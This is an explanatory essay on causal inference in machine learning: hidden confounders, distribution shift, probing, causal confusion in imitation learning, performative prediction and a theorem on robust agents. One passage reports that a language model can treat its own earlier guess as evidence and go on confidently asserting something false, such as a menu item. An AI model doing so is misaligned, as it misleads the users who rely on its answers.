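# Whether learned predictors infer hidden causes outside their training distribution

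## Hidden causes, correlations and changed conditions

A learned predictor is a model trained on examples to output a label, a number or the next item in a sequence. The examples come from a source, such as one hospital's patient records or a large body of text, and the probability distribution behind that source is the training distribution. The data often leave out a variable that helped produce them, called a hidden cause or latent variable. For example, a hospital may record test results and diagnoses but not patients' incomes, which can affect both.

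A predictor can do well on such data by estimating the hidden cause internally and computing its output from that estimate. It can also do well by learning the correlations that the hidden cause produces among the recorded variables, without estimating the cause itself. Both methods can score equally well while conditions stay the same, but that may change under a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on.

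### Ordinary training and its blind spot

The standard way to train a predictor is to choose, from some family of models, the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong an output is, ERM looks for the model f that minimises

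R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Data often come from several environments, which are labelled subsets that each reflect one set of conditions, such as one hospital. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compares training objectives and explains that ERM pools the data from all environments. The ERM formula doesn't depend on which hospital an example came from, so if an association helps prediction in three hospitals and hurts it in a fourth, only its net effect on the average loss matters.

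Under standard conditions, ERM guarantees that as the number of independent training draws from one fixed distribution grows, the chosen model's error on new draws from that distribution approaches the lowest the model family allows. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) call this weak generalisation in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*. They borrow the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's distinction between imitating a mechanism on the inputs that training covers, which the theory of ERM covers, and identifying the mechanism itself.

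Practitioners usually test a model on a random part of the data held back from training. A model can pass this test without learning the intended rule, as a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures from the same source, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects to other positions, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. The original pictures fitted at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

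No held-out set from the same source could have exposed this, because two rules that agree on every picture the source can produce have the same loss on every sample from it, however large. Rules rarely agree this completely on real data, but the problem remains. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), a paper on detecting such failures, uses the example of waterbirds, which photographs tend to show against water. A model that detects water will then appear to detect waterbirds, and if waterbirds on land are rare in the data, its mistakes on them will barely change its average loss. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, which is an association that helps prediction in training but no longer holds when conditions change, and a rule that scores well by using one is called a shortcut.

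When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learning method determines which one the predictor learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it is designed to respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears in the image. Such built-in tendencies are called a method's inductive bias.

### Seeing and doing

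A causal graph draws variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. If storks (X) brought babies (Y), the graph would be X → Y; if babies attracted storks, it would be X ← Y. More plausibly, a third variable U, such as economic development, influences both, giving X ← U → Y. If nobody records U, it is a hidden common cause, or confounder. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that all three graphs can produce the same range of joint distributions over X and Y. Without further assumptions, it is therefore impossible to determine which graph is correct from stork and birth counts alone, however many are collected.

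The graphs do disagree about what happens when somebody acts. An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes; the notation is do(X = x). In the graph, it deletes every arrow into X. With a common cause U, and possibly an arrow from X to Y as well, the two probabilities are

seeing: P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

doing: P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u).

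Only the last factor differs. Observing X = x is evidence about the hidden cause, so it changes the weights from P(u) to P(u | x), whereas forcing X to be x provides no such evidence and leaves them at P(u).

A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that U is whether a region is rural or urban, and that half of a country's regions are rural. Of the rural regions, 80% have storks and 70% have high birth rates. Of the urban regions, 20% have storks and 20% have high birth rates. Within each kind of region, storks and births are independent. Then 60% of the regions with storks have high birth rates, compared with 30% of those without. No predictor that sees only storks can do better than to report these two percentages. But if someone released storks in every region, the share with high birth rates would stay at 45%.

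### How conditions change

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. P(X) denotes the distribution of inputs, and P(Y) denotes the frequencies of the labels.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of measuring stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but a given altitude implies roughly the same average temperature in both. In a label shift, the label frequencies change but P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common with no change in its symptoms. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction.

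Reweighting the training examples can correct for covariate shift and label shift. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) describes this for a model that moves from one hospital to another. For covariate shift, the old examples are reweighted so that their inputs occur as often as they do in the new hospital, and for label shift the same is done with their labels. The first correction assumes that the probability of each label given the input is the same in both hospitals, and the second assumes that the probability of each input given the label is the same. If a hidden cause affects both inputs and labels and is more common in one hospital than the other, both assumptions can fail.

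In the stork example, suppose a second country has the same kinds of rural and urban regions, but only a tenth of its regions are rural.

| | Half of regions rural | A tenth rural |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with storks | 50% | 26% |
| Regions with high birth rates | 45% | 25% |
| High birth rates among regions with storks | 60% | 35% |
| Storks among regions with high birth rates | 67% | 37% |

Every row changes, although storks and births behave as before within each kind of region. A predictor with the exactly correct P(Y | X) for the first country is badly wrong in the second. In the formula for seeing, P(y | x, u) stays the same, but the weights P(u | x) change because they depend on how common each u is. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) contains a short general proof of this.

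The type of shift depends on which variables the hidden cause U directly influences. If U influences only X, which in turn influences Y, a change in U produces a covariate shift. If U influences only Y, which in turn influences X, it produces a label shift. Reddy and colleagues show that if U directly influences both, all three shifts can occur at once. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a linear regression of Y on X fitted to the pooled data has a negative slope.

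Knowledge of the hidden cause would make the repair easy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the correction, with p for the old conditions and q for the new:

q(y | x) ∝ Σᵤ p(y | x, u) p(u | x) · q(u)/p(u).

In the stork example, this adjustment corrects the old 60% to 35% using only the new share of rural regions, with no new birth records. Predictors that capture hidden causes are useful in practice because what they have learned about each value of U can remain valid when the values become more or less common.

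### Identifiable, represented, used

Claims that a model "has learned the hidden cause" tend to run together three separate questions.

Only a mathematical proof can settle whether a hidden cause is identifiable, meaning that the available data and assumptions fix it uniquely, up to stated ambiguities. Data on storks and births alone do not identify the hidden cause of their correlation, but extra variables can make it identifiable. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume that the source data also contain a proxy for the hidden subgroup, such as the region where a patient lives, which is a noisy sign of income. They also assume that the data contain a set of intermediate concepts, such as a physician's summary, through which the features and the label are linked within each subgroup. If the subgroup has no more categories than the proxy and the features have, and some further conditions hold,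 its relation to everything else is identifiable up to relabelling, which means the groups can be told apart but not named.

A proof of this kind is about data and assumptions, so it doesn't establish what any particular network will learn. A network may fail to find a cause that the data determine. It may also learn the right rule from data that fit several rules, if its inductive bias happens to favour the right one.

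Researchers usually use probes to test whether a trained model represents the hidden cause. A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, trained to predict a given quantity from another model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about the quantity.

A probe cannot show whether a model's output depends on the information the probe finds, or whether it still does when conditions change. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, explains that researchers fit the probe after the original model is trained and without reference to that model's task, so the result is only a correlation between activations and a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, notes that some information may be "leftover"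 from earlier processing and never used by later steps. Belinkov reports that probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. He and two colleagues also trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations. A probe can also detect something other than the property it is meant to find. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses probes for whether a statement is true that failed on negated sentences, and had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in their training set.

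To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image network that counts objects. They copied activations from a picture with two objects into the network's run on a picture with one, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, probes at that position did poorly, but copying the activations changed the answer. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the activations being probed.

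A probe that reads a network's internal estimates accurately can still give poor directions for editing them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that predicts the output of a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must keep a running probability for each state, so the correct internal estimate is known exactly. A least-squares probe read these probabilities with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. A second probe, with a penalty on large weights, had about forty times the error. The researchers then shifted the activations along the directions each probe had found and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the shifted probabilities. The error was 0.21 for edits made with the first probe and 0.002 for edits made with the second.

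This happens because least squares sets the probe's weight along each principal direction of the activations to their covariance with the target divided by their variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a small covariance, even if the output doesn't depend on it. The network was using the estimate, although the best-scoring probe pointed away from it.

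Negative results from removing probe directions can be hard to interpret. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could decode many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, but removing the probes' directions had little more effect than removing random ones. The network may not use those variables, or it may use different directions from the ones the probes found.

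Even when a clean edit shows that a model uses its representation of a hidden cause, the result covers only the inputs that the researchers tried, which mostly resemble the training data. Direct evidence about changed conditions comes from stress tests, which measure the model's behaviour on inputs chosen to reveal what it relies on. A model that fails may lack a representation of the hidden cause, or may have one and not use it, and a model that passes may rely on a different shortcut that the test left intact.

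### Kinds of "outside"

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the phrase "outside the training distribution" for not specifying which mechanism changed. In the second stork country, every region was of a familiar kind and only the proportions were new. In harder cases, the model faces inputs of a kind that was absent from its training data.

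A learned predictor may encounter new combinations of familiar factors, such as a red cube after training on red balls and blue cubes. *AnyGoal* (2026) studies this case for world models, which predict what follows from an action. The laws of motion stay fixed, but the test combines states and actions that never occurred together in training. Predictors that make the same predictions for every state-action pair in training may make different predictions for these new pairs.

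A learned predictor may meet values beyond its training range, such as altitudes of 4,000 metres when the training data stop at 2,000. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls this problem ill-posed unless one assumes some relation between the old range and the new. Kilbertus and colleagues describe the usual hope as an "intuitive belief" that nature's laws are continuous and that a model that fits one stretch of a law has approximately identified the whole. They find this more plausible when a model predicts effects from causes than when it infers causes from effects. Most image classification does the latter, inferring from a picture what produced it. The boundary of the training range is also hard to draw for data like images. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that when inputs have very many dimensions, most test points lie outside the convex hull of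 the training data (the smallest convex region that contains it), so that on a strict reading nearly every test is an extrapolation.

Somebody may also intervene in a new way. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers how to use experiments that switch off single genes in cells to predict the effect of switching off two at once. This is also a new combination of familiar settings, so the categories overlap. A first intervention after purely observational training is different because the input need not look unusual. A region where somebody has just released storks has the same X as a region that always had them. The right prediction is 45% in one case and 60% in the other, but a model that receives only X cannot distinguish them.

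## The argument that more data cannot reveal a hidden cause

Counts of storks and births cannot show which causal graph produced them, no matter how many are collected. A 2022 post on an online forum for AI safety research used similar reasoning to question whether scaling alone could make large neural networks generally competent. Scaling here means training ever larger networks by ERM on ever larger fixed datasets. The post argued that such training leaves models causally confused, meaning mistaken about which parts of the world cause which others, and that these mistakes would probably matter most when people use a model trained for prediction to make decisions.

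### Shorts, ice cream and sun

In the post's example, people tend to wear shorts (X) and buy ice cream (Y) when the sun is out (Z). A model receives records of clothing and purchases but not of the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.90 in sun and 0.25 without it, so the best forecast for a person in shorts is

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.90 · P(Z=1 | X=1) + 0.25 · P(Z=0 | X=1).

The post weights the two figures by P(Z), the overall frequency of sun. That is right only if clothing and weather are independent, which they aren't here. The correct weight is P(Z | X=1), which also changes with the climate, so the conclusion still holds.

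Suppose that half of all days in a town are sunny, as are 80% of the days on which a person wears shorts and 20% of the other days. Suppose also that shorts have no effect of their own on anybody's appetite for ice cream. The best forecast is then 0.77 for a person in shorts and 0.38 for a person in other clothes. More records from the same town would only pin down these two numbers more precisely. Yet if a shopkeeper made everyone wear shorts, the probability of a purchase would stay at 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.575. (Weighting by P(Z), as the post does, gives this number. Its formula answers the question about handing out shorts, not the one about forecasting.)

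In a second town, only 20% of shorts days are sunny, and the forecast should be 0.38 instead of 0.77. If people there dress for the weather as they do in the first town, about one day in seventeen is sunny.

Adding records from the second town to the training data doesn't solve the problem. If nine-tenths of the shorts days in the pooled data come from the first town, ERM forecasts 0.73 for both towns, which is slightly too low for the first and far too high for the second. The paper concludes that diverse data are not enough. Either the training data must have the same mix of conditions as the place where the model is used, or they need environment labels, which let a model learn a separate forecast for each town.

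The arithmetic is hard to dispute for a model that receives only X, but most replies to the post deny that this describes large networks.

### Inferring the weather from other customers

*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on the post, objects that a deep network can discover variables missing from its data. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream become more common together, a network may learn to represent something that influences all three.

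A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that the prior chance of sun is 0.20, that purchases depend only on the weather, and that customers decide independently of one another once the weather is fixed. Three customers have come in today and all three bought ice cream. By Bayes' rule,

P(Z=1 | three purchases) = 0.20 · 0.90³ / (0.20 · 0.90³ + 0.80 · 0.25³) ≈ 0.92.

The forecast for a fourth customer, whose clothing is unknown, rises from 0.38 to 0.85. Even a model that wrongly assumed the first town's 50% chance of sun would end up at 0.89, so three observations correct most of the error caused by the change of climate. The model needs neither a weather record nor a label for the town. This kind of inference lowers the average loss on records of whole days, so ERM on those records would favour it.

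The authors answered that a model trained on fixed data can hypothesise such variables but needs environment labels or data from interventions to establish which variables, or which of their values, are correct. The commenter had mentioned Gregor Mendel, who discovered hereditary factors long before anyone could alter them. The authors replied that Mendel had needed to intervene to discover them.

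Their answer is too strong as a claim about the values of a hidden variable. Several customers on one day are several noisy signs of the same weather, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved that such signs can identify a hidden variable up to relabelling under suitable conditions. Their answer is better founded as a claim about causes. Suppose, for example, that people choose shorts with the same probabilities as in the first town, 0.8 in sun and 0.2 without it.

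| | Before any sales | After three sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sun | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Forecast for a customer who chose shorts | 0.575 | 0.89 |
| Forecast for a customer whom the shopkeeper put in shorts | 0.38 | 0.85 |

As with the storks, the choice of shorts is evidence about the hidden cause, the weather, only when it is unforced. The two forecasts move closer together as the sales accumulate, because the weather becomes less uncertain and the shorts add less information about it. Confusing seeing with doing therefore produces a smaller error when the context is good.

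But the bottom row assumes that the weather influences clothing and not the other way round, and that nothing else influences both clothing and purchases. The sales records don't establish either assumption. Suppose some customers wear shorts and want ice cream because they are going to the beach. Other customers' purchases don't show who is making that trip, so even when the weather is certain, shorts would still predict ice cream without causing anyone to buy it. The same records would also be consistent with shorts making people want ice cream. A network could forecast perfectly in both cases without representing anything that distinguishes them.

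### Text that describes causes

Other commenters pointed out that a language model's training text is full of statements about causes. Books and papers report that the moon causes tides and explain why a correlation can mislead. People learn most of their science this way too, without repeating the experiments.

This reply undercuts the premise that a fixed dataset contains only passive observations. A written report of an experiment contains information about an intervention, even though the model reading it did not perform the intervention. Such reports help only with questions that somebody has investigated and written about, or with new questions that the model can answer by combining reports.

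Proponents of this argument accepted that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They thought it plausible, but less certain, that a model would use the same knowledge in its internal computations. A model might correctly explain that handing out shorts doesn't increase ice cream sales, yet still rely on clothing when it plans how to raise them. *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs* (Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler, 2022), an early test, found that language models did worse on causal questions when the form of the text and its content suggested different answers. Those models are now several generations old, so the result shows that the worry was reasonable at the time but is weak evidence about current systems.

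A related reply is that one hidden weather variable explains shorts, sunscreen and ice cream more compactly than a long list of pairwise correlations, so larger models might compress the list into that variable. This is a reason to expect a good predictor to contain hidden variables, but a weaker reason to expect it to have the correct causal arrows. Two causal graphs can describe the same observations equally compactly and still predict different effects from interventions.

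### Fine-tuning on the right kind of data

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing to train it on a smaller set of data from its intended use. The paper argues that if this means more ERM on newly collected records, the model may learn the spurious correlations in those records instead.

In the second town, fine-tuning on local records would bring the forecast for people in shorts down to the correct 0.38. But if the shopkeeper put everyone in shorts, the probability of a purchase would be 0.29, because so few days there are sunny. The fine-tuned model would forecast well but overstate the effect of shorts. If the shopkeeper tossed a coin to decide who had to wear shorts, clothing would carry no information about the weather, and ordinary ERM on those records would give 0.29. Both models have the same training objective and differ only in how the shopkeeper collected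 their data.

One commenter cited experiments suggesting that networks often learn the right features in their initial training and need only a new final layer to use them. A new final layer can help in cases like the waterbirds, where the bird is visible in the picture, but not when the input contains no trace of the cause.

The paper also warns that a system's own actions can change its surroundings suddenly, and that the harm may be done before anyone has collected the data for an update.

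### Copying an expert's actions

Imitation learning provides evidence that a model's own actions can create a distribution shift. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, researchers train a model on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action, then let it act on its predictions.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car. The model receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for more than an instant, the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the recordings. A model can therefore achieve a low training error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same network with the dashboard masked has to learn from the road,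 and it drives well.

A sign of this problem is that extra information improves a model's predictions but worsens its performance at the task. De Haan and colleagues cite another group's earlier experiment in a near-photorealistic video game. A model that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When it drove, it covered about half the distance the other model did and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely between runs. De Haan and colleagues also ran tests on Atari games, printing the previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, this lowered both the model's error on held-out demonstrations and its score in the game.

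Unlike in the weather example, the expert's inputs here are all visible, but the learner doesn't know which ones the expert responds to, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. More demonstrations of the same kind often did not reveal which ones. Across the tasks, the models that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up.

Interventions identified the true causes in simple settings. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore (2ⁿ choices for n inputs). They then let it act under different choices and used the rewards to work out which inputs to keep. On two standard control tasks, this worked within tens of trial runs. The method assumes that each input corresponds to a separate factor in the world, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the factors together.

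Outside knowledge can replace the trial runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings, but assumes that the misleading factor is the expert's previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked, and still describes causal confusion as a common problem. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to find a cup by the position of a bowl that was always beside it in training.

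### Treating one's own outputs as evidence

A model that predicts an expert perfectly can still go wrong when it acts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location Θ always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's choice A and the outcome O, but not Θ. Since the expert always wins, the model correctly learns that, in these records, opening either box is always followed by the prize.

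Now the model chooses. It has no information about the location, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as though the expert had made it, it infers that the prize must be in that box and predicts success with certainty. The correct probability is one half:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

This is the same formula for doing as in the stork example. The model instead used the formula for seeing, which is valid here only if whoever chose the action had information about θ. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion.

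Feedback may not quickly correct a model that counts its own choices as an expert's. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25, and the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model also counts its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, so a losing pull doubles them. In two of the three sample runs shown for this policy, the model settled mostly on a wrong arm. In the three runs where it treated its actions as interventions, it moved towards the best arm every time. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often the failure occurs.

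Language models face a version of this problem because the text a model produces becomes part of the input for its next prediction. In the training data, writers who stated something confidently usually had some reason to. So if a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it can then treat its own sentence as evidence that they are. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the answer clear, and large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information.

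Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who can see the hidden variable reveals what the right action would have been. Recordings can't provide this, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a different value of the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would remain true even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. They say that learning the same policy from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable, but they leave open how to do it.

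### Forecasts that change their target

A forecast can also change the data when people respond to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model classifies as risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default. Predictions that influence the outcome they predict are called performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, notes that this influence is sometimes intended, as when a forecast of illness prompts treatment that prevents it.

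Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data its own use would produce.

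In one of their examples, the stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts an event with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2, training on data from before the model's release gives θ = μ = 0.2. For X = +1, the forecast is then 0.70, but its influence raises the true probability to 0.74. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, and both the forecast and the true probability are 0.75. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33. It forecasts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's because the exaggerated forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

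Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers stronger reactions. He assumes that the average outcome is

αf\*(x) + βh(x),

where h is the model in use and f\* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a platform that predicts how long people will watch it. The coefficients α and β give the strength of the signal and of the model's influence. Records collected under one model reveal only the sum, however many there are. Two rounds of retraining, with each new model put to use in turn, are enough to calculate β and recover αf\*. Replacing the model works as an intervention that separates the hidden signal from the model's influence. The calculation depends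 on the influence being linear and constant over time.

The same kind of loop arises when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Ortega and colleagues warned that in the extreme case such training only confirms a model's biases. *Performative Prediction* (2023) is a later survey that shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper. It reports a proof that this retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough, although retraining can converge without removing an error.

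### The premises in 2026

The post's premises about the data and the objective still hold for the first stage of training large language models. In that stage, a model learns from a fixed body of text that omits many of the causes behind what it records, and the objective rewards any correlation that lowers the loss. The post's conclusion about prediction applies where the context leaves the hidden cause uncertain, and its conclusion about interventions applies where neither the text nor the model's assumptions are enough to answer the causal question.

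The premise that training is passive now holds for only part of the process. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, for example by writing and running a program, and receives a reward that depends on the result. A system rewarded for ice cream sales that handed out shorts at random times would learn that the shorts made no difference. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning avoids the self-delusion because it normally treats an action as something the agent sets, not as evidence about the world. Experiments on small models suggest that passive training can sometimes prepare an agent to experiment later.

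Reward can also introduce confusion, especially when developers learn it from people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Tien et al. (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that rewards learned this way were highly sensitive to spurious features and to increases in the size of the reward model. *Causal Machine Learning* reports that this confusion appeared in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. These were small models of robot behaviour, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in language models.

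The premise that people will use predictors to act fits 2026 better than 2022, since language models now carry out long tasks with software tools. The authors were least sure whether fine-tuning can override the spurious correlations a model learned from its original data. Success on the tasks used for reward training doesn't show that it can, because a model can learn the right actions on those tasks and still rely on the old correlations on others.

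## What a system that adapts to many shifts must have learned

A predictor trained on pooled observations may fail when conditions change, because the observations often fit several causal graphs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead ask what an agent must have learned about the causes of its data if it keeps making good decisions through a very large set of changes. An agent here is anything that chooses outputs to score well, such as an image classifier or a doctor. They prove that the choices of an agent that adapts this well contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities, including those of some hidden causes.

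A similar claim has circulated since 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. A regulator that always does the same thing also fits that description.

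### Regret and the set of shifts

In the decision task that Richens and Everitt study, chance variables describe the environment, and the agent sees some of them before making one decision. Its policy gives the probability of each decision for each possible input. The score, which decision theorists call utility, is a known function of the decision and the environment. In image classification, for example, the decision is the predicted label and the score is the negative of the loss.

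Regret is the expected score that an agent gives up by not following the best policy:

δ = E[score | best policy] − E[score | agent's policy].

An agent's regret after a shift is how far it falls short of the best policy for the new conditions. In a guessing game that awards one point for each correct guess, an agent with a regret of 0.05 falls behind the best possible player by an average of one point every twenty rounds.

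Richens and Everitt model each shift as an intervention. The basic kind is a local intervention, which changes one variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are setting the variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. They avoid more general interventions because these can presuppose part of the graph. For instance, making the number of storks depend on birth rates creates a cycle if birth rates already depend on storks.

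The set also includes shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs, and mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random with known probabilities. Mixtures make the set very broad, because a mixture of interventions that each fix every chance variable can produce any joint distribution of those variables. The set still leaves out shifts that add new variables or change which cases enter the data.

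### The theorem and its assumptions

The result rests on these assumptions:

- The chance variables each have finitely many values, and they include every common cause of any two of them. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
- The decision has no effect on any chance variable that influences the score. Richens and Everitt call such a task unmediated. Labelling a photograph qualifies, but steering a car does not.
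- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment.
- Whoever reconstructs the graph knows the list of variables and the scoring function, and can obtain the agent's policy for every mixture of local interventions.

If the agent is optimal under all these shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the score, directly or through other variables. These include variables that influence the score only because the agent uses them as inputs.

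The result holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment whose probabilities and scores are drawn from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, in a task where only the average affects the expected score.

If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the error in each of the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The reconstructed graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit some for weak effects. Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies. The model also works for other scores on the same variables, so an agent that adapts to every shift in one task has the information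 it needs for many others.

### Reading probabilities from guesses

A simplified example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent guesses whether an event will occur and gets a point if it is right. An observer wants to find p, the event's probability under some shift. The observer adds a lottery that prevents the event with probability q and otherwise leaves its probability at p. The agent knows the shift and q, but not the lottery's outcome.

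The event now has probability (1 − q)p. The best guess is "yes" while this is above one half and "no" once it falls below, so the guess switches when

(1 − q)p = 1/2, which gives p = 1 / (2(1 − q)).

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.8. If p is below one half, the agent says "no" from the start, so the observer uses a lottery that sometimes forces the event to happen. In both cases the agent answers only yes or no, and the observer works out p from the point where the answer changes.

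Repeating this under different shifts recovers a causal graph. In the stork example, suppose the agent must guess whether a region has a high birth rate. It cannot see whether the region is rural or urban, but it knows when somebody has set this variable from outside. The theorem requires such shifts on every relevant variable, even those that, like this one, nobody could set at will in practice. The observer fixes both the kind of region and the presence of storks, then looks for the switch.

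| Shift | Outcome forced by the lottery | Guess switches at | Implied chance of a high birth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, storks present | Low birth rate | q = 0.29 | 70% |
| Rural, storks absent | Low birth rate | q = 0.29 | 70% |
| Urban, storks present | High birth rate | q = 0.375 | 20% |
| Urban, storks absent | High birth rate | q = 0.375 | 20% |

Throughout the proof, one variable is a direct cause of another if changing it, with all the rest held fixed, changes the other's probability. The kind of region still affects births when storks are fixed, so an arrow runs from region to births. There is no arrow from storks to births, because storks have no effect once the kind of region is fixed.

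The observer can then work backwards to find how common rural regions are. The observer fixes the storks but leaves the kind of region and the birth rate alone. The agent's switch now implies a 45% chance of a high birth rate. Since 0.7r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.45, the observer can infer that the rural share r is one half, even though the agent never saw the kind of region.

Storks don't affect births, but the theorem covers them because they are one of the agent's inputs. Suppose that with probability 1 − q somebody makes a region rural and its birth rate high, and doesn't interfere with the storks. With probability q, somebody releases storks and makes the birth rate low. The agent sees storks. If storks settle in a fraction s of rural regions, the two possibilities have weights (1 − q)s and q, so the best guess about the birth rate switches when q/(1 − q) = s. If the agent switches at q = 0.44,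 s is about 0.8. Richens and Everitt prove that steps like these can be repeated along every causal path to the score, each adding only one unknown.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If p is 0.8 and regret is at most 0.05, the switch can lie anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, and the observer's estimate of p can lie anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. If intervening on another variable lowered p to 0.75, the observer might not detect the change, and would then leave out the arrow from that variable.

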